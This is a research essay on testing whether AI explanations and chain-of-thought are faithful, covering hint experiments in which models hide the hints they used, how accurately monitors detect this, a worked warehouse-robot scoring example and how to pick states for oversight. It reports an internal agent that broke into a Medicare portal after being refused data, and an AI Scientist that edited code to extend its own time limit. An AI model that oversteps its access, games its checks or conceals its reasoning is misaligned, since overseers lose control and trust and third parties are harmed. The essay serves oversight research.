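Driving models show a similar problem when they give their reasoning and action in a single response. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examines models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then output a path. A response counts as consistent only if it passes five checks, such as whether the description fits the camera image and whether the path carries out the named manoeuvre. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the responses and agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases on each check.

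The researchers trained one driving model to be consistent. On about 20,000 ordinary scenes from Germany, 61.4% of its responses passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to predict accurate paths. The consistency-trained model's path matched the manoeuvre it named in 82.5% of cases. It therefore departed from its stated conclusion far more often than the poker agents did, although some of the mismatches may be errors by the judge.

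They also used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 of the scenes. The same model's reasoning responded appropriately to the hazard in 18.2% of these scenes, and its path did so in 31.8%. Both responded appropriately, with the reasoning supporting the manoeuvre, in only five scenes (7.6%). Each of the other models achieved this in three, so the claimed improvement of 1.6 times comes from a difference of two scenes.

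The two tests measure different things, so the fall from 61.4% to 7.6% is not a measure of lost faithfulness. A model that neither mentions a fire nor reacts to it fails the hazard test, but its account of its driving may still match its path. The separate rates are more informative. In at least nine scenes, the path responded to a hazard but the reasoning did not. This is the reverse of the workplace scenarios, where the stated judgment was right and the preferred action was wrong. Someone who read only the stated reasons would underestimate the agent in those driving scenes and overestimate it in the workplace scenarios. None of the models had been trained on generated images, so they may respond differently to real hazards.

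### Which prompts are a fair test

Much of the evidence against stated reasons comes from tests with hints. The evaluator gives a model a question it previously got wrong and adds a hint to the answer, such as a remark by a professor or a leaked piece of grading code. If the model now answers correctly, it presumably used the hint, so its chain of thought should mention the hint. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the professor's remark 60% of the time and the grading code 0% of the time.

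*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, disputes what such results imply for monitoring. METR found two problems with Anthropic's design. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could get the right answer on its second attempt by luck. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same questions twice without any clue, it corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers. The clues were also so simple that the model could use them without writing anything down, and METR sees no strong reason to expect the model to mention such clues.

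METR replaced the questions with difficult mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, and wrote 131 clues of varying complexity. One clue gives the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To test whether a clue required reasoning, METR asked the model to solve it without any working and counted how often it succeeded. In 21,272 runs with clues that models needed reasoning to use, METR found only three in which the text plausibly hid what the model was doing.

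That result depends on a relaxed definition, under which reasoning counts as faithful if it mentions the clue or shows every major step in working it out. Reasoning that attributes the numbers to a dream still passes if it shows the arithmetic. Under the stricter definition, which requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. Part of the disagreement with Anthropic is therefore about what an explanation has to contain.

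METR also tested whether another model could detect the use of a clue from the reasoning. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well with simple clues that went unacknowledged in the reasoning. But if only one run in 1,000 used a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for every real case. METR notes that its setup was artificial because it told the models to use the clues and used different kinds of prompt for the runs with and without clues.

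*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) extended an experiment by Emmons and colleagues, which had covered only Google's Gemini models, to 11 newer models from six families. The experiment gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers. A simple hint stated the answer, while a complex one might give it as the letter (X + D) mod 4. Counting from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which is C.

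When given a simple hint, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than they chose that answer with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points. Dhoot notes that the smaller increase could mean that models disclose hints more often when they have to reason, or that they failed to decode the hint and so had nothing to disclose.

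Dhoot also measured how much each model needs its reasoning:

$$\text{necessity} = \text{accuracy with reasoning} - \text{accuracy when answering at once}$$

Most models needed to reason to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Difficulty thus depends on both the task and the model, so an evaluator who wants to separate easy states from hard ones has to measure it for each agent. Whether a model needed to reason was also a poor predictor of whether it would conceal a hint. When models followed a hint, they failed to mention it less than 30% of the time for every combination of model and task, including those where they didn't need to reason. Dhoot suggests that current training encourages this openness, and that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

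Two other papers from 2026 are less reassuring. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* disputes the idea that reasoning is safe to rely on if the model needs it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* points out that most attempts to make monitoring fail use explicit influences, and tests implicit ones across a wider range of tasks.

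Measured faithfulness also depends on the content of the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An evaluator could report almost any level of faithfulness for this model by changing the mixture of hints. The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the final answer omitted the influence of a misleading hint in 55.4% of the cases where the chain of thought mentioned it. In 11.8% of all cases where the hint influenced the model, neither text mentioned it.

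*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a short text has to leave out most of a highly parallel computation, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. This defence is fair if the omitted factor was minor, but if the hint decided the answer, a reader who doesn't know about it will wrongly expect the same answer when the hint is removed.

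Both sides of the dispute can be right, because detecting a behaviour is different from describing its cause. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one does not establish the other. In one of their case studies, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint from an authority had changed. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence about the reasoning.

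In their other study, models analysed code for security flaws. Altering a model's internal activity along a direction associated with identifying a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the stated step affects the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, which could see the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%.

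Whether a prompt is a fair test therefore depends on what the agent will be doing. METR expects complex plans, such as sabotage, to show up in the reasoning, but accepts that simple behaviour may not. One of its examples of simple behaviour is taking an applicant's ethnicity or sex into account when reviewing a résumé, which needs little reasoning but can do harm by denying someone a job. Simple hints are a reasonable test for an agent that screens applicants, while complex ones are more relevant to an agent that could carry out a long plan unsupervised.

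### Language models that explain other agents

A language model can also explain the behaviour of a different agent, and an evaluator can then check the model's claims by experiment. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun et al., 2026) presents FAX, a system with this check built in. FAX drafts an explanation, splits it into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent. Suppose the draft includes the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. FAX removes the iron from the state and has the agent choose again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. If the choice changes in the way the claim implies, FAX can keep the claim. If the result is unclear, FAX leaves the claim out or marks it as uncertain.

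Kim and colleagues evaluated FAX in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. They trained one agent to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Each of the benchmark's 41 scenarios consists of an agent, a state and a question, such as why the agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword. For each explanation, a language model writes five predictions of what the agent would do after a particular edit to the state. The score is the share of predictions that come true when the agent runs on the edited states.

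FAX scored 0.46, while the strongest competing method scored 0.20. FAX scored 0.17 without the verification step, and 0.18 when asked to reflect on its draft without running any tests. The explanations were about equally fluent in all three versions, so fluency doesn't indicate whether an explanation is right.

The benchmark tests the agent in edited copies of the scenario's state, and the explanation's claims determine the edits. Two explanations of the same decision are therefore tested on different states, and one that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a fixed set of states that doesn't depend on the explanation. The procedure doesn't favour common, dangerous or rare states, and if an explanation never mentions monsters, the benchmark may never test what the agent does near one. FAX has an advantage in this benchmark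 because it has already checked its claims with the same kind of edit used for scoring.

A second set of tests shows that the choice of agent affects the result. On three familiar datasets, including one on diabetes, a language model that never examined the classifier it was explaining scored 0.74, ahead of FAX at 0.70. It could guess the classifier's behaviour from general knowledge. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the uninformed model's score fell to 0.60 in the paper's table, or 0.68 in its text, while FAX scored 0.71. States in which an agent does what anyone would expect are therefore a weak test of an explanation.

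The same kind of experiment can test a language-model agent's explanation of its own action. If its stated reason for declining a meeting is a calendar clash, the evaluator can remove the clash from the context and run the agent again, several times if its choices vary. A hint test is a special case in which the edit adds or removes a clue.

An explainer may also fail to notice that the agent's information is wrong. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (ICML 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini explained an agent that works with German electricity grid data. The researchers altered the agent's input by 600 megawatts at each step, which shifted its estimate of the grid's state by 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of capacity. None of 30 explanations mentioned the problem.

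Even if the 30 trials were independent, this result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9.5%, by the same calculation as for a clean record of 30 tests. The study also tested only one size of error and did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. A shift of 0.9% may be hard for any observer to notice. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

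In another test, each model defended objectively wrong actions in 16 to 19 of 20 cases (80% to 95%), a sample too small to rank the models. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt encouraged agreement with the agent. A more neutral prompt might have produced fewer defences.

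## One pair of explanations scored under each weighting

Each experiment so far used its own agents and explanations, so the results don't show how much a score depends on the weights alone. An invented example can keep the agent and explanations fixed and change only the weights. This one uses a warehouse robot and two surrogate policies meant to predict its actions, with numbers simple enough to check by hand.

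### The robot and its two explanations

The robot makes 1,000 decisions in a shift. It has three possible actions each time and always takes the one with the highest value.

| State | Number | Action values | Action gap | Q-value spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 900 | 10, 9.9, 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Junction | 90 | 10, 6, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ledge of a loading dock | 9 | 10, 9.5, −90 | 0.5 | 100 |
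| Person in its path | 1 | 10, −90, −90 | 100 | 100 |

The side of a corridor the robot keeps to hardly matters, while a wrong turn at a junction makes it take a detour. At a ledge, one of the three actions sends it over the edge. When a person is in the way, the robot stops, and either of the other actions would hit the person.

Explanation X correctly predicts the robot's action in every state except the last, where it predicts that the robot will drive on. Explanation Y is correct in the states involving the person, the junctions and the ledges, but in 270 of the corridor states it predicts the second-best action.

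Action values as close as those in the corridors occur in practice. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that an agent playing the Atari game Seaquest had an average action gap of about 0.04 and an average state value of about 15. The gap was about 0.3% of the value, compared with 1% in the corridors. With gaps this small, many of the preferences that Y gets wrong may be accidents of training, like the delivery robot's preference for one side of the pillar.

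### Seven scores for the same mistakes

| Weighting | X | Y | Corridor states that equal one person state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 99.9% | 73.0% | 1 |
| Action gap | 82.0% | 95.1% | 1,000 |
| Q-value spread | 94.7% | 92.9% | 200 |
| Best-minus-mean | 91.9% | 93.4% | 333 |
| Each kind of state counted equally | 75% | 92.5% | 900 |
| Total regret (lower is better) | 100 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Harm to people only | 0% | 100% | no number is enough |

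For the action gap, the total weight is

$$900 \times 0.1 + 90 \times 4 + 9 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 100 = 554.5$$

X loses the 100 for the person and scores 454.5/554.5, or 82.0%. Y loses 270 × 0.1 = 27 and scores 527.5/554.5, or 95.1%.

For the Q-value spread, the total is

$$900 \times 0.5 + 90 \times 5 + 9 \times 100 + 1 \times 100 = 1{,}900$$

X again loses 100 and scores 94.7%. Y now loses 270 × 0.5 = 135 and scores 92.9%.

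The last column of the table explains every reversal. X has one error in a state with the person and Y has 270 in corridor states, so Y scores better whenever a state with the person has more than 270 times the weight of a corridor state. Equal weighting, which Qian and colleagues use, is far below that threshold, and weighting by the action gap is far above it.

X scores higher under the spread because this weighting counts each of Y's corridor errors as 0.5, the loss from the worst action there, although the action Y names loses only 0.1. With fewer than 200 corridor errors, Y would have scored higher under this weighting too. The ledges also bring the two scores closer together, since they carry almost half of the total weight and both explanations are correct on them.

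Best-minus-mean puts Y ahead, even though researchers use it, like the spread, to find critical states. Huang and colleagues counted a state as critical only if its best-minus-mean score was above a threshold. In the warehouse, a threshold of 1 removes the corridors and leaves 100 states, in which X scores 99% and Y scores 100%.

Y leads when each kind of state has equal weight, but only because the corridors count as one kind. If an evaluator split them into ten equal types, each with 27 of Y's errors, X would lead by 92.3% to 76.9%.

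Regret gives the same ranking as the action gap because none of the mistakes is worse than the second-best action. The two measures would diverge if an explanation predicted that the robot drives off the dock at all nine ledges. That explanation would score 99.2% when weighted by the action gap, but its total regret would be 900.

Low regret doesn't guarantee a good description either. An explanation that named the second-best action in all 900 corridor states would agree with the robot only 10% of the time, but its regret would be 90, lower than X's. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly criticizes VIPER's value-based loss for not explicitly modeling fidelity to the original policy.

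### A reward that leaves out injury

Now suppose the robot's designers forgot to include injury in the reward. The only penalty for hitting a person is then a short delay, so the values in the last state become 10, 9 and 9. The robot still stops, and X and Y make the same predictions as before.

| Weighting | X | Y | Corridor states that equal one person state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action gap | 99.8% | 94.1% | 10 |
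| Q-value spread | 99.9% | 92.5% | 2 |
| Best-minus-mean | 99.9% | 92.8% | 3.3 |
| Total regret (lower is better) | 1 | 27 | 10 |

X is now ahead on all four measures, although a wrong action endangers the people in the warehouse as much as before. With a threshold of 1 for best-minus-mean, the person's state would now drop out of the sample too, because its best action exceeds the average by only 0.67. Both explanations would then score 100%. Equal weight, counting by kind and the harm-only score don't use the reward, so they stay the same.

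Measuring the loss in a simulator wouldn't help if the evaluator measured it in reward. Grushin and colleagues see the use of reward units as a strength of their true criticality because those units tie it to outcomes that matter in the application, but this holds only for outcomes the reward includes. Here the simulator would give the same loss of 1 in reward for driving on.

Real reward functions have had similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the car that crashed the higher score.

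They also worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function scored leaving it parked above driving it. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would still have scored higher if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Most of the reward functions included collisions but penalised them too lightly, which lowers a value-based weight in the same way as leaving them out.

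A reward can also count things that don't matter in themselves. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed rewarded particular behaviour, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or steering straight, as well as outcomes. An agent trained this way will have different action values for drifting and for staying centred on an empty road, so a value-based weight will give that state some importance. All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. A collision penalty chosen this way may be good for training, but it wasn't meant to measure how bad a collision is.

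One remedy is to measure safety separately from reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may choose to collide despite a penalty of −100, because it expects more reward elsewhere, the penalty has the wrong scale, or it estimates values badly in unfamiliar situations. The book recommends optimising reward only among policies that keep the safety measure within a set limit.

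*CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, includes such costs for hitting obstacles, speeding, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving the permitted area. Most of these costs are all-or-nothing. A weight computed from them would reflect a collision that the reward leaves out, but it would be the same whether the collision scratched a shelf or injured a person.

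### Obeying an explanation and trusting it

There are two ways to rely on an explanation, and they call for different measures. Someone obeys it by carrying out the actions it predicts, for example by letting a surrogate control the robot. The loss is then the total regret. Someone trusts an explanation by leaving the robot in control and using the predictions to decide where it needs watching. The danger is then a harmful action that the robot takes and the explanation fails to predict:

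$$M = \sum_s \max\left(0,\; h(s, a_{\text{robot}}) - h(s, \hat{a}(s))\right)$$

Here $\hat{a}(s)$ is the action the explanation predicts, and $h$ is the harm an action does, on a scale that doesn't depend on the reward. We set $h$ to 100 for hitting a person and 0 for anything else.

So far the robot has always stopped for the person, so there was no harmful action to miss, and $M$ is zero for both explanations. Anyone who follows X as instructions will hit the person. As a prediction of the robot's behavior, though, X is a false alarm, and people who rely on it will guard against a collision that the robot was never going to cause.

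In a second version of the example, the robot's reward still leaves out injury, but stopping now delays the robot and a collision doesn't. Driving straight on is worth 10 and the other two actions are worth 9, so the robot hits the person. Y predicts this, while X, still wrong only in this state, predicts that the robot will stop.

| Person in the path | Robot stops, X predicts driving on | Robot drives on, X predicts stopping |
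|---|---|---|
| Robot's action values | 10, 9, 9 | 10, 9, 9 |
| X's total regret, from those values | 1 | 1 |
| Result of obeying X | Collision | No collision |
| Result of trusting X | Needless supervision | Unexpected collision |
| Harm that X misses | 0 | 100 |

The values are the same three numbers as before, so the value-based scores are unchanged. Weighted by the action gap, X still scores 99.8% and Y still scores 94.1%, even though X now hides the only dangerous thing the robot does. This robot rates the harmful action highest, so by its own values it loses a little by stopping and nothing by hitting someone.

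More accurate values would only partly solve the problem. If an auditor used the original values, in which a collision subtracts 100, X's prediction would have a regret of −100 in this state, measured against the robot's own action. The predicted action would be better than the robot's, but X would still be a misleading description of the robot. The auditor could still use those values to weight the states, because the action gap for the person would again be 100 and X's score would fall back to 82.0%.

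Researchers sometimes treat evidence that an explanation works when followed as evidence that it can be trusted. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) argues that its explanations are more trustworthy because an agent that follows them can complete the task. This is good evidence that the explanations work as instructions, but it doesn't show whether the original agent does something dangerous that they leave out. According to Huang and colleagues, people who trust a robot too much expect it to act correctly in situations it can't handle, which may lead to injuries and damage.

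An explanation can also describe how an agent pursues its task more accurately than it describes the danger the agent is in. Shefin and colleagues scored the two separately and found that, for their navigation agent under normal conditions, the explanation's estimates of future risk had an error of 44.5%, compared with 30.4% for future reward. Someone using that explanation to decide when to intervene would be relying on the risk estimates, which are less accurate.

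Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a general way to make the purpose explicit. They value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The evaluator has to specify that decision in advance, along with the possible situations, their probabilities and the payoff for each choice.

In the warehouse, a manager might have to decide whether to post a guard beside the robot. Suppose a guard costs 1 and prevents any collision, and a collision costs 100. If the robot stops for people, a manager who trusts X spends 1 on an unneeded guard, and one who trusts Y loses nothing. If the robot doesn't stop, the manager who trusts X posts no guard and loses 100, while the one who trusts Y spends 1 on a guard.

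This calculation assumes that the manager reads the explanation correctly and acts on it, which people often don't do. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions.

### What each weight requires

| Weighting | What the evaluator needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | The agent's action in each sampled state | Many trivial mistakes outweigh one serious one |
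| Action gap | Accurate values for the two best actions | It overlooks a disastrous third action, as at the ledges |
| Q-value spread | Values for every action, including those the agent never takes | It charges every mistake as if it were the worst one |
| Regret from action values | An accurate value for the predicted action | It forgives any number of harmless mistakes and misses costs the reward leaves out |
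| Regret measured in a simulator | A simulator that can return to a state, and repeated runs if outcomes vary | It is slow and counts only the losses that the evaluator records |
| Each kind counted equally | A way to group the states, and each group's frequency to recover an ordinary average | The ranking depends on how finely the evaluator divides the states |
| Harm weight | A scale of harm and a way to recognise harmful actions | It misses harms left off the scale |

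In this example, counting only harm to people would also give a score of 100% to an explanation that was wrong in the other 999 states. The score under this weighting is based on a single comparison, so it can only be 0% or 100%.

A harm weight is often the hardest to set, because someone has to decide how much worse an injury is than a detour. But the evaluator may not need an exact figure. If every other state has a weight of 1, Y scores higher whenever the person's state has a weight above 270. So the evaluator only has to judge whether a wrong prediction about hitting someone matters more than 270 wrong predictions about which side of an empty corridor the robot will take. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest testing a range of plausible payoffs, instead of picking one, for decisions with uncertain payoffs.

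## Choosing states for the oversight of deployed agents

The warehouse example included a complete list of states and how often each one occurs. Nobody has such a list for a deployed agent, so its overseer has to decide where to look for states and which ones a reviewer should examine. Those choices depend on how the overseer will use the explanation.

### Approval, intervention and investigation

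Someone who approves an agent for deployment has to predict how it will behave in conditions where it has not yet worked, so the states used to test an explanation should come from those conditions. If a delivery robot is about to move to a new building, the states should come from that building rather than from the robot's record in the old one. The approver also needs to search specifically for dangerous states, because a few weeks of trials may contain none. An explanation that is faithful in those states can still give the approver grounds to refuse, for example by correctly predicting a collision.

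A supervisor who has to decide when to step in needs correct predictions while there is still time to act. The states to test are therefore those shortly before a harmful action, and how long before depends on how fast a person can respond. If an office agent is about to delete a folder, the useful state is after it has chosen the folder but before it runs the command. The sample also needs near misses, in which the agent could easily have done harm but did not. An explanation that predicts a deletion whenever the agent opens a folder will catch every deletion, but supervisors will soon ignore it because of the false alarms. The agent's own importance scores are only a partial guide to these states. For one of Grushin and colleagues' agents, 47% of losses followed the top-scoring 5% of moments, but far fewer did for the other.

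An investigator of a harmful event starts from the few states that led up to it, and average fidelity over the previous year is almost irrelevant to the investigation. Suppose an agent deleted a client's file and said it did so because the file was a duplicate. The investigator can rerun the agent without the other copy, and then, as a comparison, with only the file's name changed. These tests require saved records of the agent's full context, version and tool responses.

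### An agent that broke into a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

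OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the access took place during internal training and evaluation, so the agent was not a deployed product. A deployed agent with similar abilities and the same task could do the same.

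The people harmed had no part in the task. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, had to investigate the flaw and secure its server. A harm scale that counted only losses to the user or developer would have given this state hardly any weight.

To understand the break-in, an investigator would look closely at the moment after the first refusal, when the agent could have reported that the data were unavailable. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) recounts another case in which an agent went past a limit. The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research, had a time limit for its experiments. When experiments ran over, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster. These cases suggest that it is worth testing any agent in states where a rule or a lack of access has just stopped it.

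Random sampling would almost never find such an event. OpenAI found this one in a retrospective review of "billions" of runs and had documented it by 12 August. The company notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in.

### What a selection procedure needs

The harm scale has to exist before anyone selects states, because it determines which groups to look for. It should measure harm independently of the agent's reward, for example by how many people an action affects, how badly, and whether anyone can undo it. The scale also has to suit the explanation's purpose, and Shanklin and colleagues' explanatory, institutional and normative grounds are one way to justify the choice.

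No single source supplies all the states an overseer needs:

| Source | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Real situations and how often they occur | Anything that hasn't happened yet |
| Simulation | Dangerous situations without the danger | Whatever the simulator's designers left out |
| Targeted search | Rare failures of this particular agent | How often those failures occur in normal use |
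| Past incidents | Harms that people have suffered, including outsiders | New kinds of harm and unreported ones |

Evaluators who draw states from logs should record the probability of drawing each one, so that they can use importance sampling to estimate the average over all logged states. States from past incidents usually have no known sampling probability, so evaluators should report results on them separately. An average that included them would not describe any real population of states.

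The results need to include each group's score and number of checks as well as the average. A score of 100% at the ledges is weak evidence if it comes from only 12 checks, because the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 22%.

Evaluators also have to state the conditions they tested, such as the agent's version, its tools, its users' languages and the sites where it works. The explanation may still be right outside those conditions, but it is untested there, so a supervisor who sees the agent operating outside them should go back to watching its actions directly.

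An explanation needs a new test after any change to the agent's model, instructions, tools or surroundings. An easy first step is to run the new version on the stored states. If the explanation matched the old version in 95% of those states, and the new version acts differently from the old one in 8%, then the explanation matches the new version in between 87% and 97% of them. The lower figure applies if every change occurred where the explanation used to be right, and the higher one if the changes corrected all the old mismatches (5% of states) and created new ones in the remaining 3%. Comparing the explanation directly with the new version gives the exact figure for the stored states, but the new version may also reach states that the old one never did, so the evaluator still has to collect fresh ones.

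Someone other than the explanation's author should choose the states. An author who knows the 400 test states can add 400 exceptions to a surrogate policy and score 100% without improving it anywhere else. Similarly, a developer could train a language-model agent to acknowledge only the hints that appear in a known test. The selection rules can be public if the evaluator draws the states after the author submits the explanation. Old test states are still useful for comparing versions of an agent, but not for independently testing an explanation whose author has seen them.

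### A budget of 400 checks

Suppose an office agent makes 100,000 decisions a day. Of these, 200 are irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, and reviewers have time to check 400 decisions. They could sample uniformly from all 100,000, or spend half of the checks on each group:

| | Uniform sample | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible decisions checked per day | 0.8 on average | All 200 |
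| Routine decisions checked per day | 399.2 on average | 200 of 99,800 |
| Average time to check 200 irreversible decisions | 250 days | 1 day |
| Standard error of routine fidelity, if it is 95% | 1.1 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |

With uniform sampling, reviewers would see no irreversible decisions on about 45% of days. The split removes this problem but makes the figure for routine decisions slightly less precise.

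The evaluator can still recover the overall score by weighting each group's fidelity by its share of the day's decisions:

$$F = 0.998\,F_{\text{routine}} + 0.002\,F_{\text{irreversible}}$$

If the explanation matches the agent in 190 of the 200 routine checks (95%) and 120 of the 200 irreversible ones (60%), the overall score is 94.9%, almost the same as for routine decisions alone. Pooling the 400 checks would give 77.5%, which is far too low as an estimate of the overall score. The explanation was wrong about 80 irreversible decisions, and the 60% has no sampling error for that day because the reviewers checked every irreversible decision.

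The split depends on correct labels. Suppose the program that labels decisions recognises deletions but not commands that overwrite a file, and so misses 50 of the 200 irreversible decisions. The evaluator checks the 150 that the program found and draws the other 250 checks from the remaining 99,850 decisions, with about a 12% chance of drawing any of the 50 that were missed. If the explanation is wrong only about overwriting, the score for irreversible decisions will be perfect and the daily report will probably show no sign of the error.

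Mislabelling doesn't bias the overall score, as long as the evaluator draws at random within each labelled group and weights the groups by their labelled sizes. It does make the separate score for irreversible decisions less reliable, and the sample was split to get that score. An evaluator can reduce the risk by using some checks on borderline cases. If 2,000 of the decisions labelled routine changed a file, and all 50 missed decisions are among them, an evaluator who checks 100 of the 2,000 would find 2.5 of the 50 on average, which is enough on most days to show that the labels need fixing.

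### Right answers from the wrong procedure

Reviewers also need to know what to compare in each state. In a study published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the results fell within the benchmark's tolerance. The team found the shortcut only when they examined the procedure.

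An explanation that the agent "averages over the flies" would have predicted its results but misdescribed its method. Data in which the best-recorded fly was much faster than the others would have exposed the error. A selection procedure should therefore include states where rival explanations predict different results, even if those states are neither dangerous nor rare.

In another task, agents had to label the video frames in which a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by a frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. If the leg changes phase every ten frames, the shift mislabels one frame in ten. With an average accuracy of 90%, the errors would look like ordinary noise, but checking the frames around each phase change would show that they all occur there.

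Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only with enough knowledge of the agent, a clear view of its actions and real control over it. A pause button, for example, is little help if the person can't tell when to press it. They also warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. These are good reasons to direct attention to selected states. But their detailed cases come from benchmark tasks in one laboratory, where the team examined the records after the runs. The cases show how a failure can get past a check of the results, but not how often that happens in deployed agents.

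They also rightly call agents' own accounts a poor substitute for reliable audit records. However, they assume that a model writes its chain of thought after the fact, which is no longer usual, and METR's results suggest that a chain of thought can still reveal complex behaviour. An overseer can use such text as long as independent records are available to check it against.

### What the law requires

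The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. Its human-oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

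The transparency rule on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a system's instructions to give its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. An evaluator could use the foreseeable circumstances as a list of states in which to test an explanation, but the article doesn't require this.

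After release, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* page. Deployers must monitor the system using the provider's instructions, according to the firm's page on Article 26. The provider therefore largely determines what a deployer watches for, which is a weakness if the provider also wrote the explanation.

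None of these four articles specifies which states to use when testing explanations or requires a fidelity score. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in automated decisions, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes their requirements as less specific than the EU's.

Most of the European duties do not apply yet. As the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the articles on oversight, transparency and deployers:

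| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The postponement doesn't list the chapter that contains the monitoring duty. But the duty concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

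The amended law creates two opportunities to improve state selection. First, the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use the template to ask providers which states they test and why. Second, the EU's AI Office becomes the enforcer for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many language-model agents. The Office can order a company to provide access to such a system and explanations relating to it, and can appoint independent auditors. "Explanations" here presumably means the company's answers to questions, but an auditor with access could choose test states that the company has not seen.

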